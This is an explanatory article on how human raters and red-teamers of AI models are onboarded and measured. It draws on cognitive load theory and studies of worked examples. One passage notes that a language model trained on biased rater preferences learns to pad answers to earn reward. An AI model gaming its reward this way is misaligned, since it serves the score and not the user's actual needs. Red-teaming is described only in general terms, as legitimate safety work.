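# Training human raters and red-teamers: worked examples, cognitive load and evaluator accuracy

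## What human evaluators do and how their accuracy is measured

Human evaluators judge the outputs of AI models, and developers use their judgements to train and test those models. Most are raters, who compare or grade outputs by given criteria. Some are red-teamers, who try to make a model fail or produce something harmful so that its developer can record and fix the fault. This is now a large industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that projects for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can include more than ten thousand people.

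Few researchers have directly studied how best to train evaluators. Most of the useful evidence comes from the psychology of learning and from older kinds of rating, such as essay marking. The best way to train evaluators also depends on what counts as good work, because a course can make raters agree more with each other without making their ratings more accurate.

### The three jobs

The simplest job to describe is marking a preference pair, where a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert gives an example about the capital of France in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. One response is just "Paris". The other, which the rater prefers, adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Even here, the rater has to decide whether the extra detail helps and whether the date is right. Some interfaces also ask how much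 better the preferred response is (an early one at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had an eight-point scale with no tie), but almost every developer reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on it.

Those labels train a reward model, which is a model that gives any response a single number, meant to predict how well raters would like it. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

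P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A has a reward of 2 and the other response has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the rewards on each pair to make the raters' choices more probable. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that earn a high reward. Raters' random errors partly cancel out in this process, but habits they share do not. If raters favour longer answers whether or not the length is useful, the reward model learns to reward length, and the language model learns to pad its answers.

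Some evaluators grade responses with a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels or weights. Fortune (2026) describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. A rubric for a memo on whether to buy a company might award points for a correct valuation and deduct points for ignoring the company's debts. The total can be used as a reward in training or a score in a test. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference pairs are the two dominant ways to supervise models in fields where no program can check the answer. Some developers combine them. The raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side.

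Red-teamers don't follow a fixed script. In a first-person account carried by Magzter, a screenwriter who does this work describes assessing whether a chatbot's tone is natural or flat in some tasks, and coaxing models into giving dangerous instructions they ought to refuse in others. Each red-teaming task has a goal, a series of attempts and a record of what the model wrote. The developer can use the record to train the model to refuse next time, or to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. There is usually no correct answer to match, so red-teaming needs its own measures of success.

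### What people still do in 2026

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, note that model judges working from rubrics now score a large share of open-ended output. Much of the human work has moved to writing the criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese text of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people did tasks that each took hours. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal.

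People also supply the labels that researchers use to test model judges. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups of people separately labelled whether research reports and coding sessions met each line of a rubric. Some of the coding sessions ran to 180 turns, and the labelling took about 500 person-hours. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), people rated a random tenth of the material, and the researchers let a model grade the full set only after it had met reliability criteria fixed in advance. A mistake in a reference label probably does more damage than a mistake in one preference pair among a hundred thousand, because it can distort the evaluation of every judge that researchers test against it.

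Ordinary preference labels are still in use. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) uses a training pool of about 109,000 pairs that includes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which professional annotators compare responses and write their reasons. The pool also contains code pairs made by planting bugs in working programs, and these pairs need no rater.

### Onboarding

Onboarding means all the instruction, practice and testing an evaluator goes through before the work counts. It usually begins with written guidelines. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They explain how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert says most such documents are never published. Evaluators then see examples that show the judgement the company wants and, ideally, the reason for it, before they do practice items with feedback.

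Candidates often then have to pass a qualifying test. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of paid online piecework, cites evidence that such tests screen out unprepared workers and so raise the quality of the output. Turning away weak raters raises the average without teaching anyone anything, so a company that combines a course with a test cannot tell from its graduates' scores whether the course improved the raters or the test selected better ones.

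The last part is calibration, which means checking and correcting a rater against gold items, for which trusted judges have already decided the correct judgement. It can happen before the work starts or between sessions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply content-moderation rules, had its annotators go through a shared pilot set before they began and left those items out of the agreement figures. The stated aim was to make their criteria consistent, including the criteria for when a case is underdetermined, without forcing agreement on ambiguous cases. *StoryAlign* (2026), which collected ratings of short fiction, reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of annotations.

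Many evaluators get much less than this. A contractor in the 凤凰网 article had an onboarding call for her second Mercor job 45 minutes after signing the contract, on a Sunday evening, and then worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, includes complaints about unpaid training time, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics.

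### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgements that match the gold items. Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, whether or not it is correct. Agreement is much easier to measure because it only requires two raters to see the same item, while gold items take time and trusted judges. Daniel and colleagues describe one study that relied on agreement to identify cheats, classing workers as such if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time. This rule might well misclassify a lone expert among confused beginners.

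Raw agreement also flatters raters, because two people who guessed would still coincide on some of the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 preference pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each rater instead picks the first response 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the same 80 matches give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The two groups in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge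 Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* agreed on 90.44% of rubric lines, with a kappa of 0.808.

Kappa is still a measure of agreement. It takes out luck, but two raters who share a misconception can score 1.

Accuracy can be measured only when a question has a right answer. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and it is hard to see who could write the gold item for that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two early projects on this point. Anthropic's researchers let their crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. DeepMind's researchers asked whether a response broke a particular rule, such as one against offering financial advice. That is much closer to a matter of fact, so accuracy is a suitable measure. For matters of taste, about the most one can ask is that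 a rater be consistent, and not all of them are. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why a rater misses things

Even where right answers exist, a single accuracy figure can be misleading. If 95% of the responses in a batch are harmless, a rater who marks everything harmless scores 95%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s from work on radar, addresses this by counting hits (harmful responses flagged) separately from false alarms (harmless responses flagged). It uses the rates of each to calculate sensitivity, which is the rater's ability to tell harmful from harmless, and bias, which is how harmful a response must seem before the rater flags it.

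Here are two invented raters, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses:

| | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Rater B | 60 | 2 | 79% | 2.31 | 0.90 |

The calculation converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into z-scores, which are their positions on a normal curve in standard deviations. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Bias is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a positive value means the rater sets a high bar for flagging an item.

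Both raters miss 40 harmful responses. Rater A misses them because A can barely see the difference. Rater B sees it well, but flags only the blatant cases. Suppose a supervisor tells both to flag more. If B lowers the bar to the neutral point, the theory predicts that B will catch about 88 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flag about 12 harmless ones, without having learned anything new about harm. For A to catch 88, A would have to flag around three quarters of the harmless responses too. So A needs teaching: cases of the sort A gets wrong, with an explanation of what makes them harmful. B needs to know where the company draws the line, and a course on recognising harm would mostly waste B's time. (The figures assume that the two kinds of response spread equally along a normal curve, which real ones may not. And the neutral point need not be the right one, since a company that fears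 missed harms more than false alarms will want a lower bar.)

Neither remedy would help with a contractor who told Cox about choosing at random or purposely picking the worst output. A rater who can purposely pick the worst output has good sensitivity.

### What pooling does

Companies often give the same item to several raters and take the majority verdict. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five such raters the figure is about 83.7%.

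That gain depends entirely on the raters making independent errors. If all three share the same error, such as believing that the longer answer is always better, they get the same items wrong and the majority's accuracy stays at 70%. Real groups presumably fall somewhere in between. For example, if a fifth of the items mislead every rater and the raters err independently on the rest, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many raters there are.

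This matters for training because a course can teach raters to make the same errors. Two raters who are each 70% accurate, with independent errors, agree on only 58% of two-way items (both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%). If a course teaches everyone the same flawed rule, which is also right 70% of the time, agreement rises to 100% but each rater is still only 70% accurate. The accuracy of a three-rater majority vote falls from 78.4% to 70%. A manager who tracks only agreement would wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

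Han and Kim found a milder version of this among model judges. They had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which a panel of five judges disagreed most, then compared the panel's scores with human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles more than two raters. There was no detectable gain in the match with expert ratings, which changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of casual dialogue, neither measure clearly improved. This is only indirect evidence about training people, because the judges were models and the study changed the rubric rather than giving a training course. Still, training human raters on a clearer rubric could also raise their agreement without making them more accurate, and agreement scores alone would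 not reveal the problem.

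## What cognitive load theory says about learning to judge

A rater who cannot see what makes one response better than another needs teaching. Cognitive load theory is an influential account of how to teach beginners. John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed it in the 1980s. Its main claim is that people can think about only a few unfamiliar things at once, so a lesson that presents a beginner with too many leaves little capacity for learning. Most of the experiments behind it used school subjects, especially mathematics, so applying it to raters requires some inference.

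### Solving problems without learning from them

In 1982 Sweller and two colleagues gave university students number puzzles. The students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, in any order and as often as they liked. For example, they could turn 60 into 111 by multiplying (60 × 3 = 180) and then subtracting (180 − 69 = 111). The experimenters chose the numbers so that the solution was always to alternate the two operations, starting with multiplication, until reaching the goal. Most students solved the puzzles with little trouble, but very few noticed the pattern.

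Sweller argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that people facing an unfamiliar problem tend to compare where they are with where they want to be and look for a move that narrows the gap. This often works, but it takes up so much mental capacity that the solver has little left for noticing what the successful moves have in common.

New raters can also pass training without learning the rating criteria. For example, the longer response might be the better one in 80% of practice pairs, and the software might tell trainees only whether they were right. A trainee who always picks the longer response would then score 80%, which may be enough to pass the course.

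### Working memory and schemas

Working memory holds the information a person is currently thinking about. George Miller put its capacity at about seven units and Nelson Cowan at about four, according to *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*. People lose almost all new information after about 20 seconds unless they rehearse it, according to *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning*.

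The limits on working memory apply only to new information. Long-term memory has no known limit, and it stores knowledge as schemas, which let a person handle many elements as one. That is why someone who reads English can copy out "the black cat" after a glance, while someone who has never seen the alphabet would struggle to.

A task's load on working memory depends on its element interactivity, the number of things a person must hold in mind at once because each makes sense only in relation to the others. Learning chemical symbols has low element interactivity, since a student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving a/b = c for a has high element interactivity. Load theorists count 28 interacting elements in the solution for a beginner, but one for someone who already knows it. *Learning English as a Foreign Language Writing Skills in Collaborative Settings*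 puts vocabulary lists at the low end and most writing tasks at the high end. Judging someone else's writing is presumably closer to writing than to learning a vocabulary list.

The theory divides cognitive load by its source. Intrinsic load depends on the material and what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how a teacher presents the material or what they have the learner do with it. For a rater, weighing a false claim against a pleasant tone creates intrinsic load, while searching a long PDF for the relevant rule creates extraneous load. The two loads add up, so cutting extraneous load should help most when the task is already hard.

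In the 1990s theorists added a third kind, germane load, for the effort that goes into building schemas. It explained why students who practised on varied problems reported more effort but later did better. The load theorist Slava Kalyuga has since argued, in a passage quoted in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, that germane load is "essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load". Sweller now uses the term for the working memory a learner devotes to intrinsic load, and no longer counts it as a separate source of load, but *Rethinking pre-training* still lists all three kinds.

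### What follows for training

If searching for a solution uses up the working memory that learning needs, beginners should learn more from studying a solution than from looking for one. A new rater would therefore start with worked examples, which in this case are preference pairs shown with the verdict and the reasons for it.

As the rater forms schemas, the trainer should gradually remove the worked steps. An early exercise might give all the reasoning and leave only the verdict blank. A later one might also leave out which criterion decides the case, and by the end the rater does everything alone. At that point explanations are no longer useful and can even hinder the rater, who still has to read them and match them to what they already know. Load theorists call this expertise reversal.

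The layout of an example matters too. Sweller's group found that worked examples helped with algebra, but for several years they failed to find the same benefit in geometry and physics because of how the examples were laid out. Students can follow an algebra solution line by line, but a geometry solution usually has a diagram with a list of statements underneath. A student who reads "angle ABC = angle XYZ" has to find both angles, remember them and go back to the list, a problem known as the split-attention effect. When the researchers wrote the statements onto the diagram, the worked examples helped.

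Raters who keep their guidelines in a separate document have much the same problem as the geometry students. They read a response, switch windows to look up the rule on medical advice, and come back having half forgotten the sentence they were checking.

Putting everything on one screen would be a mistake, because some of the material may be redundant. In 1991 Paul Chandler and Sweller tested a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, with sentences that described the same flow. Moving the sentences onto the diagram did not help, but students learned more when the researchers removed them, a result known as the redundancy effect. Whether to combine two parts depends on whether each makes sense alone. A note that reads "false, so fails on accuracy" means nothing without the response, so it belongs beside the offending sentence. A paragraph that repeats the point in general terms should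 probably be cut.

Speech also has a drawback, because it disappears as it is spoken. Wayne Leahy and Sweller found in 2011 that students learned less from a diagram with a long, complex spoken explanation than from the same diagram with the words in print, but learned more from speech when the explanations were short. An onboarding call therefore seems well suited to talking through an example on the screen, but not to going through the whole guidelines.

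### The load in one preference pair

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to explain to a nine-year-old, in under 100 words, why the Moon has phases. Response A is 80 words long, warm and funny, but says the Earth's shadow causes the phases. Response B is 130 words long and rather dry. It explains that we see different amounts of the Moon's sunlit half as the Moon goes round the Earth. The guidelines rank accuracy above following instructions, and following instructions above tone.

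B is better, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses and not phases. To work that out, a new rater has to deal with about 15 elements:

| What the rater must hold in mind | Elements | What a worked example does | What a better screen does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: topic, word limit, age of reader | 3 | Points out which demands affect the verdict | Keeps the prompt in view |
| Responses: explanation, length and tone of each | 6 | Directs attention to the explanations | Puts the responses side by side and counts the words |
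| Criteria: accuracy, following instructions, tone | 3 | Applies them to a real case | Lists them beside the responses |
| Priority: accuracy over instructions, instructions over tone | 2 | Shows accuracy outweighing length | Lists the criteria in order |
| Fact to check: what causes the phases | 1 | Gives the fact and shows how to check it | Puts a search box in the same window |

The count is rough, and someone else could divide the task differently. Load theorists' own counts have the same weakness, and most of them are for mathematics. One exception is a set of rules for writing a puzzle poem, which came to 14 elements. A rater also doesn't have to hold all 15 elements in mind at once, since the text stays on the screen. The task is difficult because the elements depend on each other. B's length matters only because the parent set a limit, and the limit decides which response is better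 only if the two are equally accurate.

A worked example for this pair could be short: "Check the explanations first. A's is false and B's is true. Accuracy outranks the word limit, so B wins despite being too long." The trainee no longer has to guess where to start or which difference counts. A trainee who picks A and learns only that the answer was wrong might conclude that tone doesn't matter, or that longer is better.

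However, the worked example removes the load only for that one pair. The rater faces the full load again on the next pair, unless the example has helped them build a schema such as "if only one response gets its main point wrong, the other wins". A rater with that schema can judge the Moon pair without considering length or tone, and so needs about four elements: the two explanations, the fact and the rule.

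A better screen lightens the load on every pair from the first day, but it doesn't teach raters what causes the phases of the Moon, and they still have to check. The company can also redesign the task, for example by asking whether each response is accurate before asking which is better. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* lists only two ways to lower intrinsic load: redesigning the task and increasing the user's knowledge.

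### Measuring load

Sweller (2018) acknowledged in *Measuring cognitive load* that in the 1980s cognitive load was "an assumed rather than a measured construct". The most popular measure now is a single question, introduced by Fred Paas in the early 1990s, on which learners rate their mental effort, usually from 1 to 9. It takes a minute or less. Researchers also give people a second task, such as pressing a key whenever the screen changes colour, and treat slower reactions as a sign that the main task is using more working memory. They measure pupil size too, because pupils widen with mental effort, although this seems to work less well with older people. In the ultrasound study Sweller was commenting on, which tried gaze shifts as a measure, people who reported more effort shifted their gaze less often.

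Some studies combine effort with test scores in a measure of efficiency:

E = (P − R) / √2

P is the test score and R is the rated effort, both in standard deviations from the average. If a group of trainees is 0.6 above average on accuracy and 0.4 below average on effort, E is (0.6 + 0.4) / 1.41, or about 0.71. But groups with the same E can differ greatly in accuracy, which is what a company most needs to know. A group that is average on both measures gets 0, and so does a group that is one standard deviation above average on both.

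Effort ratings are also hard to compare across studies. The best-performing group in one experiment averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale, while the worst-performing group in another averaged 2.5. Nobody knows which score marks the point of overload, which is the theory's explanation for poor learning. People also may not know why they find a task hard. Sweller points out that learners who don't realise a better layout would help are likely to blame the subject for their difficulty. For example, a rater who has always kept the guidelines in another window may just report that judging is hard.

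### Whether the theory can be wrong

Many experiments in this field never measure load. When one group learns less, the researchers conclude that its load was higher. This is circular, because the only evidence for the load is the result it is supposed to explain. The concept of germane load made this problem worse, because researchers could attribute high reported effort to germane load if a group did well and to extraneous load if it did badly, so almost any result would fit. Measuring effort has not settled the matter either. In Paas's 1992 experiment, some training methods led to better test results than others, but learners reported the same effort during practice in all of them.

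Critics also doubt that overload is common outside the laboratory, because people elsewhere can take notes, reread and slow down. Among raters, how common overload is probably depends on how they are paid. A rater paid per item has a reason to rush, and so works in conditions closer to the laboratory's than a rater paid by the hour.

Mayer (2009), in *Seeking a science of instruction*, answered a critique along these lines. He argued that finding an effect only under certain conditions can support a theory if the theory predicts those conditions. His example was the advantage of spoken over printed words alongside pictures, which tends to be strongest when the material moves fast and the learner can't control the pace, because overload should be most likely then.

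Sweller counts the theory's "continual adaptation to new data" among its main virtues. Stephen Downes, a commentator on online learning who quotes the remark, wonders whether a theory that adapts to contrary data can be proved. Defenders can at least point to the use of experiments to test it. *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research* found 16 articles that directly tested the theory in several educational psychology journals from 2020 and 2023. All but two used experiments or interventions, while the other articles in those journals mostly relied on observation.

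Good experiments can show that a teaching format works without showing that it works by reducing cognitive load. An algebra teacher can copy the format without knowing why it works, but a company that trains raters is applying it to a very different task and has to rely on the explanation to predict whether it will still work. Dropping germane load as a separate source of load does make the theory easier to test, because researchers have one less label to apply after seeing the results.

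### The case for early effort

Some psychologists think beginners should struggle more. In the 1990s Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve later performance. These conditions include spacing out practice, mixing topics, and making learners produce answers before seeing them.

The best-known example is retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

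On this view, a trainee should read the guidelines once, close them, and write out the order of the criteria from memory. The trainee should then judge practice pairs before seeing the verdicts. This trainee might do worse than others during the course but better a week later. If so, a company that compared courses by their final test would choose the wrong one.

Load theorists accept part of this, but argue in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* that added difficulty can do harm when the material already fills working memory. Ouhao Chen and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2015. Producing answers worked better than studying them when students memorised geometry formulas, which had about four elements each, but studying worked better when they calculated the area of a compound shape, which had about 25. If the same holds for raters,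 trainees should practise recalling the order of the criteria but study pairs like the Moon one with the reasoning supplied until they have some experience.

Supporters of early effort fairly reply that many load experiments are too brief to show what learning lasts, with some using lessons of only a few minutes. The two camps also explain spacing differently. In *Reply to Sana et al.’s (2022) commentary on rest-from-deliberate-learning*, Chen, Paas and Sweller defend the idea that breaks may help partly because working memory recovers during them. Their critics question their definitions and choice of studies.

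The right amount of difficulty probably also varies between people. Sana and Fenesi (2025), in *Working Memory and Instructional Fit*, review evidence that the benefits of retrieval practice and spacing depend on a learner's working memory capacity. They add that extra guidance for people with less capacity does not necessarily hold back people with more, which is useful for a company that has to give everyone the same course.

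### Judging as telling kinds apart

Research on category learning instead treats the rater as learning to tell accurate responses from plausible false ones, or general medical information from medical advice, much as a birdwatcher learns to tell similar species apart. On this account, the rater needs a good range of cases in a useful order.

Nate Kornell and Bjork tested the order of examples in 2008 by showing people paintings by a dozen artists, with some artists' work in blocks and other artists' work mixed together. People were better at naming the artist of a new painting when they had seen that artist's work mixed in with others', although most of them thought the blocks had taught them at least as well. Mixing probably helps because it draws attention to the differences between kinds. Blocks can work better when members of the same kind look so different that the learner first has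 to find out what they share.

A trainer could therefore put similar responses with different verdicts side by side. "Ask your doctor whether ibuprofen is safe with your tablets" and "Ibuprofen is safe with your tablets" differ by a few words, but the company might allow one and forbid the other. Such cases should be especially useful for a rater who can recognise harm but doesn't know exactly what the company allows. The approach looks less complete for preference pairs, where a rater often has to trade one criterion off against another, than for paintings, which each have one correct artist.

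### Where the predictions differ

| | Cognitive load theory | Desirable difficulties | Category learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner's first task | Study judged pairs with reasons | Judge pairs, then see the verdicts | Compare contrasting cases with their labels |
| Order of cases | Simple before complex | Mixed and spread over several days | Mixed, with near misses side by side |
| Where the benefit should show | On new pairs soon after training | On new pairs a week or more later | On new cases close to the line |

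These approaches overlap, since a worked example can present two contrasting cases and all three accounts would eventually have raters judge mixed cases alone. They disagree mainly about the early sessions, and a fairly simple comparison could test load theory against desirable difficulties. One group would study 20 judged pairs, while another would judge the same 20 before seeing the verdicts. Both would take a test on new gold items that day and again a week later. If the first group did better on both tests, the result would favour load theory. If it did better that day but worse a week later, the result would favour desirable difficulties.

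Whether beginners should see solved cases before they start judging may depend on the job. Deciding whether a response gives financial advice involves one rule and one text, so even a cognitive load theorist might let beginners try it almost immediately. The Moon pair involves about 15 elements, so the same theorist would want beginners to see several solved cases first.

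## Learning experiments on worked examples and fading

Psychologists have often tested the advice to show beginners solved cases first, mostly using school mathematics. In the standard experiment, a researcher randomly assigns beginners to two groups. One group studies a worked example, solves a similar problem, and repeats this with further pairs. The other group gets the same items but solves all of them. Everyone then takes the same test, without examples.

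### The algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper started this line of research with five experiments, reported in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). In the first, they compared mathematics students in Year 9, Year 11 and at university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. This was consistent with the idea that skill in algebra depends on schemas for many types of equation.

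The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help students acquire those schemas. Students got through an example much faster than they could solve a problem, and they solved later problems of the same type faster and with fewer mistakes. According to researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students who studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors as students who had spent the same time solving problems.

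The gains did not extend to problems with a different structure. Suppose a student has learned to solve (a + b)/c = d for a by multiplying both sides by c and then subtracting b. The same steps solve (p + q)/r = s for p, where only the letters differ, but not a/c + b = d, where the student has to subtract b before multiplying by c. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners learn a limited number of schemas and may need a lot of practice on a wider range of problems before they grasp the general rules.

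A new rater might have the same trouble. Someone who has studied five pairs in which a false claim decides the verdict could do well on a sixth but not know how to judge a pair in which one response reveals a stranger's address. A course therefore needs examples of each type of case the rater will meet. A final test with only familiar types would overstate what the trainees had learned.

The order of example and problem matters too. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* (Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Tamara van Gog, Liesbeth Kester and Paas taught beginners in four ways. Beginners who studied only examples, or an example before each problem, learned about equally well and did better than the other two groups. Those who tried each problem before seeing the example learned no more than those who never saw an example.

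This result is a problem for onboarding, where practice with feedback usually means judging an item and then seeing the right verdict. But learners were tested straight after the lesson, and supporters of early effort would expect a different result if the test came a week later.

### How large the benefit is

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. They screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which gave them 181 effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The average effect favoured worked examples (g = 0.48, where g is an effect size corrected for small samples).

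Suppose students who only solve problems average 60 marks on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. An effect of 0.48 means that students with worked examples average about 67. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes this as a gain of 18 percentile points, which means the average student with worked examples does better than about 68% of the students without them. The two groups still overlap a great deal, so a randomly chosen student with worked examples would score higher than a randomly chosen student without them only about 63% of the time.

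Nobody knows whether raters would gain as much. If they did, and trainees on an ordinary course averaged 75% on gold items with a standard deviation of 8 points, worked examples would raise the average to about 79%. That would mean nearly 4,000 more correct labels on 100,000 preference pairs with one rater each.

The results also vary widely. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version of the analysis as a poster, with a similar average effect of 0.43. Individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. Chance accounted for only about 6% of the variation. The researchers tested whether the type of example, the format, the students' school level or the topic explained the rest, and found no clear sign that any of them did. A company therefore can't assume that its own examples would have an effect close to the average.

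### Whether trainees should explain the examples

A learner can read a worked example without understanding it, so teachers often add a self-explanation prompt, which asks the learner to explain a step. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples* gives a typical one: "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?" A trainee rater might have to explain why a false claim outweighed a pleasant tone.

The evidence on self-explanation prompts looks contradictory. A 2018 meta-analysis of 64 studies by Bisra and colleagues found an average benefit of g = 0.55, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary of their work for teachers. But Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less in studies that added prompts.

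Part of the explanation may be that the two teams made different comparisons. Bisra and colleagues used studies in which some learners got prompts and others did the same task without them. Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used prompts with studies that didn't, and these may have differed in other ways. Suppose prompts always add 0.1 to the effect of worked examples, but researchers mostly use them on hard topics, where worked examples alone have an effect of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The studies with prompts would then average about 0.4 and those without them about 0.5, even though the prompts helped.

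The 0.55 figure also covers many tasks besides worked examples. In Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown, the average effect was 0.79 when learners studied a text but 0.36 when they studied worked examples. Only eight studies used worked examples, and the differences between tasks could be due to chance. A firmer result is that prompts had an effect of 0.67 when the comparison group got no extra explanation, but only 0.35 when it got one from the teacher or the materials. A good worked example already explains its steps, so a prompt has less to add.

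Experiments on how children learn the meaning of the equals sign fit this account. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, report that self-explanation prompts helped children who had learned only a procedure for solving equations. The prompts made no difference to children who had already heard an explanation of the underlying idea, that the two sides represent the same amount.

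Prompts to explain can also do harm. According to Learning and the Brain's *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction*, Barbieri's team suspect that many students gave poor explanations, perhaps based on misconceptions. The article mentions students who knew little about earthquakes, explained their causes badly when asked to, and learned less as a result. Prompts can also distract learners from other things they need. On a tax law task that Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe, learners with prompts wrote more about the principles but did fewer calculations, and they ended up understanding the principles better and the procedure worse. Explaining also takes time. In another experiment, learners with prompts spent about 75 minutes on the task, compared with 45 for the others.

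Prompts to explain seem to be more useful when learners get help with explaining. In a meta-analysis of mathematics studies, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that prompts improved conceptual understanding more when learners were first trained to explain, or could choose from a list or fill in blanks. Robert Atkinson, Alexander Renkl and Mary Margaret Merrill used structured prompts like these in two experiments on probability in 2003 and found effects between 0.45 and 0.81. The two studies of multiple-choice prompts in Bisra's analysis had a weaker average effect of 0.24, so giving learners a list does not guarantee a strong effect.

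One sensible version for raters would show a trainee the verdict on a pair, ask which criterion decided it, and then show the trusted judge's reason. In 2012 Cho and Jonassen found that learners did about as well with their own explanations as with supplied ones, and better when they compared the two. The answers would also help the trainer spot trainees who agree with the verdicts for the wrong reasons.

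### Examples with mistakes in them

An erroneous example contains a mistake that learners either find themselves or have explained to them. For raters, the mistake has to be in the judgment, since most preference pairs contain a flawed response anyway. An erroneous example for the Moon pair might read, "A is warm, funny and within the word limit, so A wins." The trainee would have to notice that the rater never checked the explanation of the Moon's phases.

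In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from experiments in 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with solving problems. The average benefit of erroneous examples was small (g = 0.136), placing the average learner who used them ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. Learners gained more when they had to explain the error, or read an explanation of it, than when they saw only the error. This makes sense, because copying an erroneous solution is no use, whereas a learner can copy a correct one without fully understanding it.

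Researchers disagree about whether to mix correct and erroneous examples. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples, although the type of example made no clear difference in the earlier version of their analysis. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) cites seven studies that compared a mixture directly with correct examples alone. Six favoured the mixture, especially those in which learners had to compare the correct and erroneous solutions. These direct comparisons are better evidence because both groups of learners had the same topic and took the same test.

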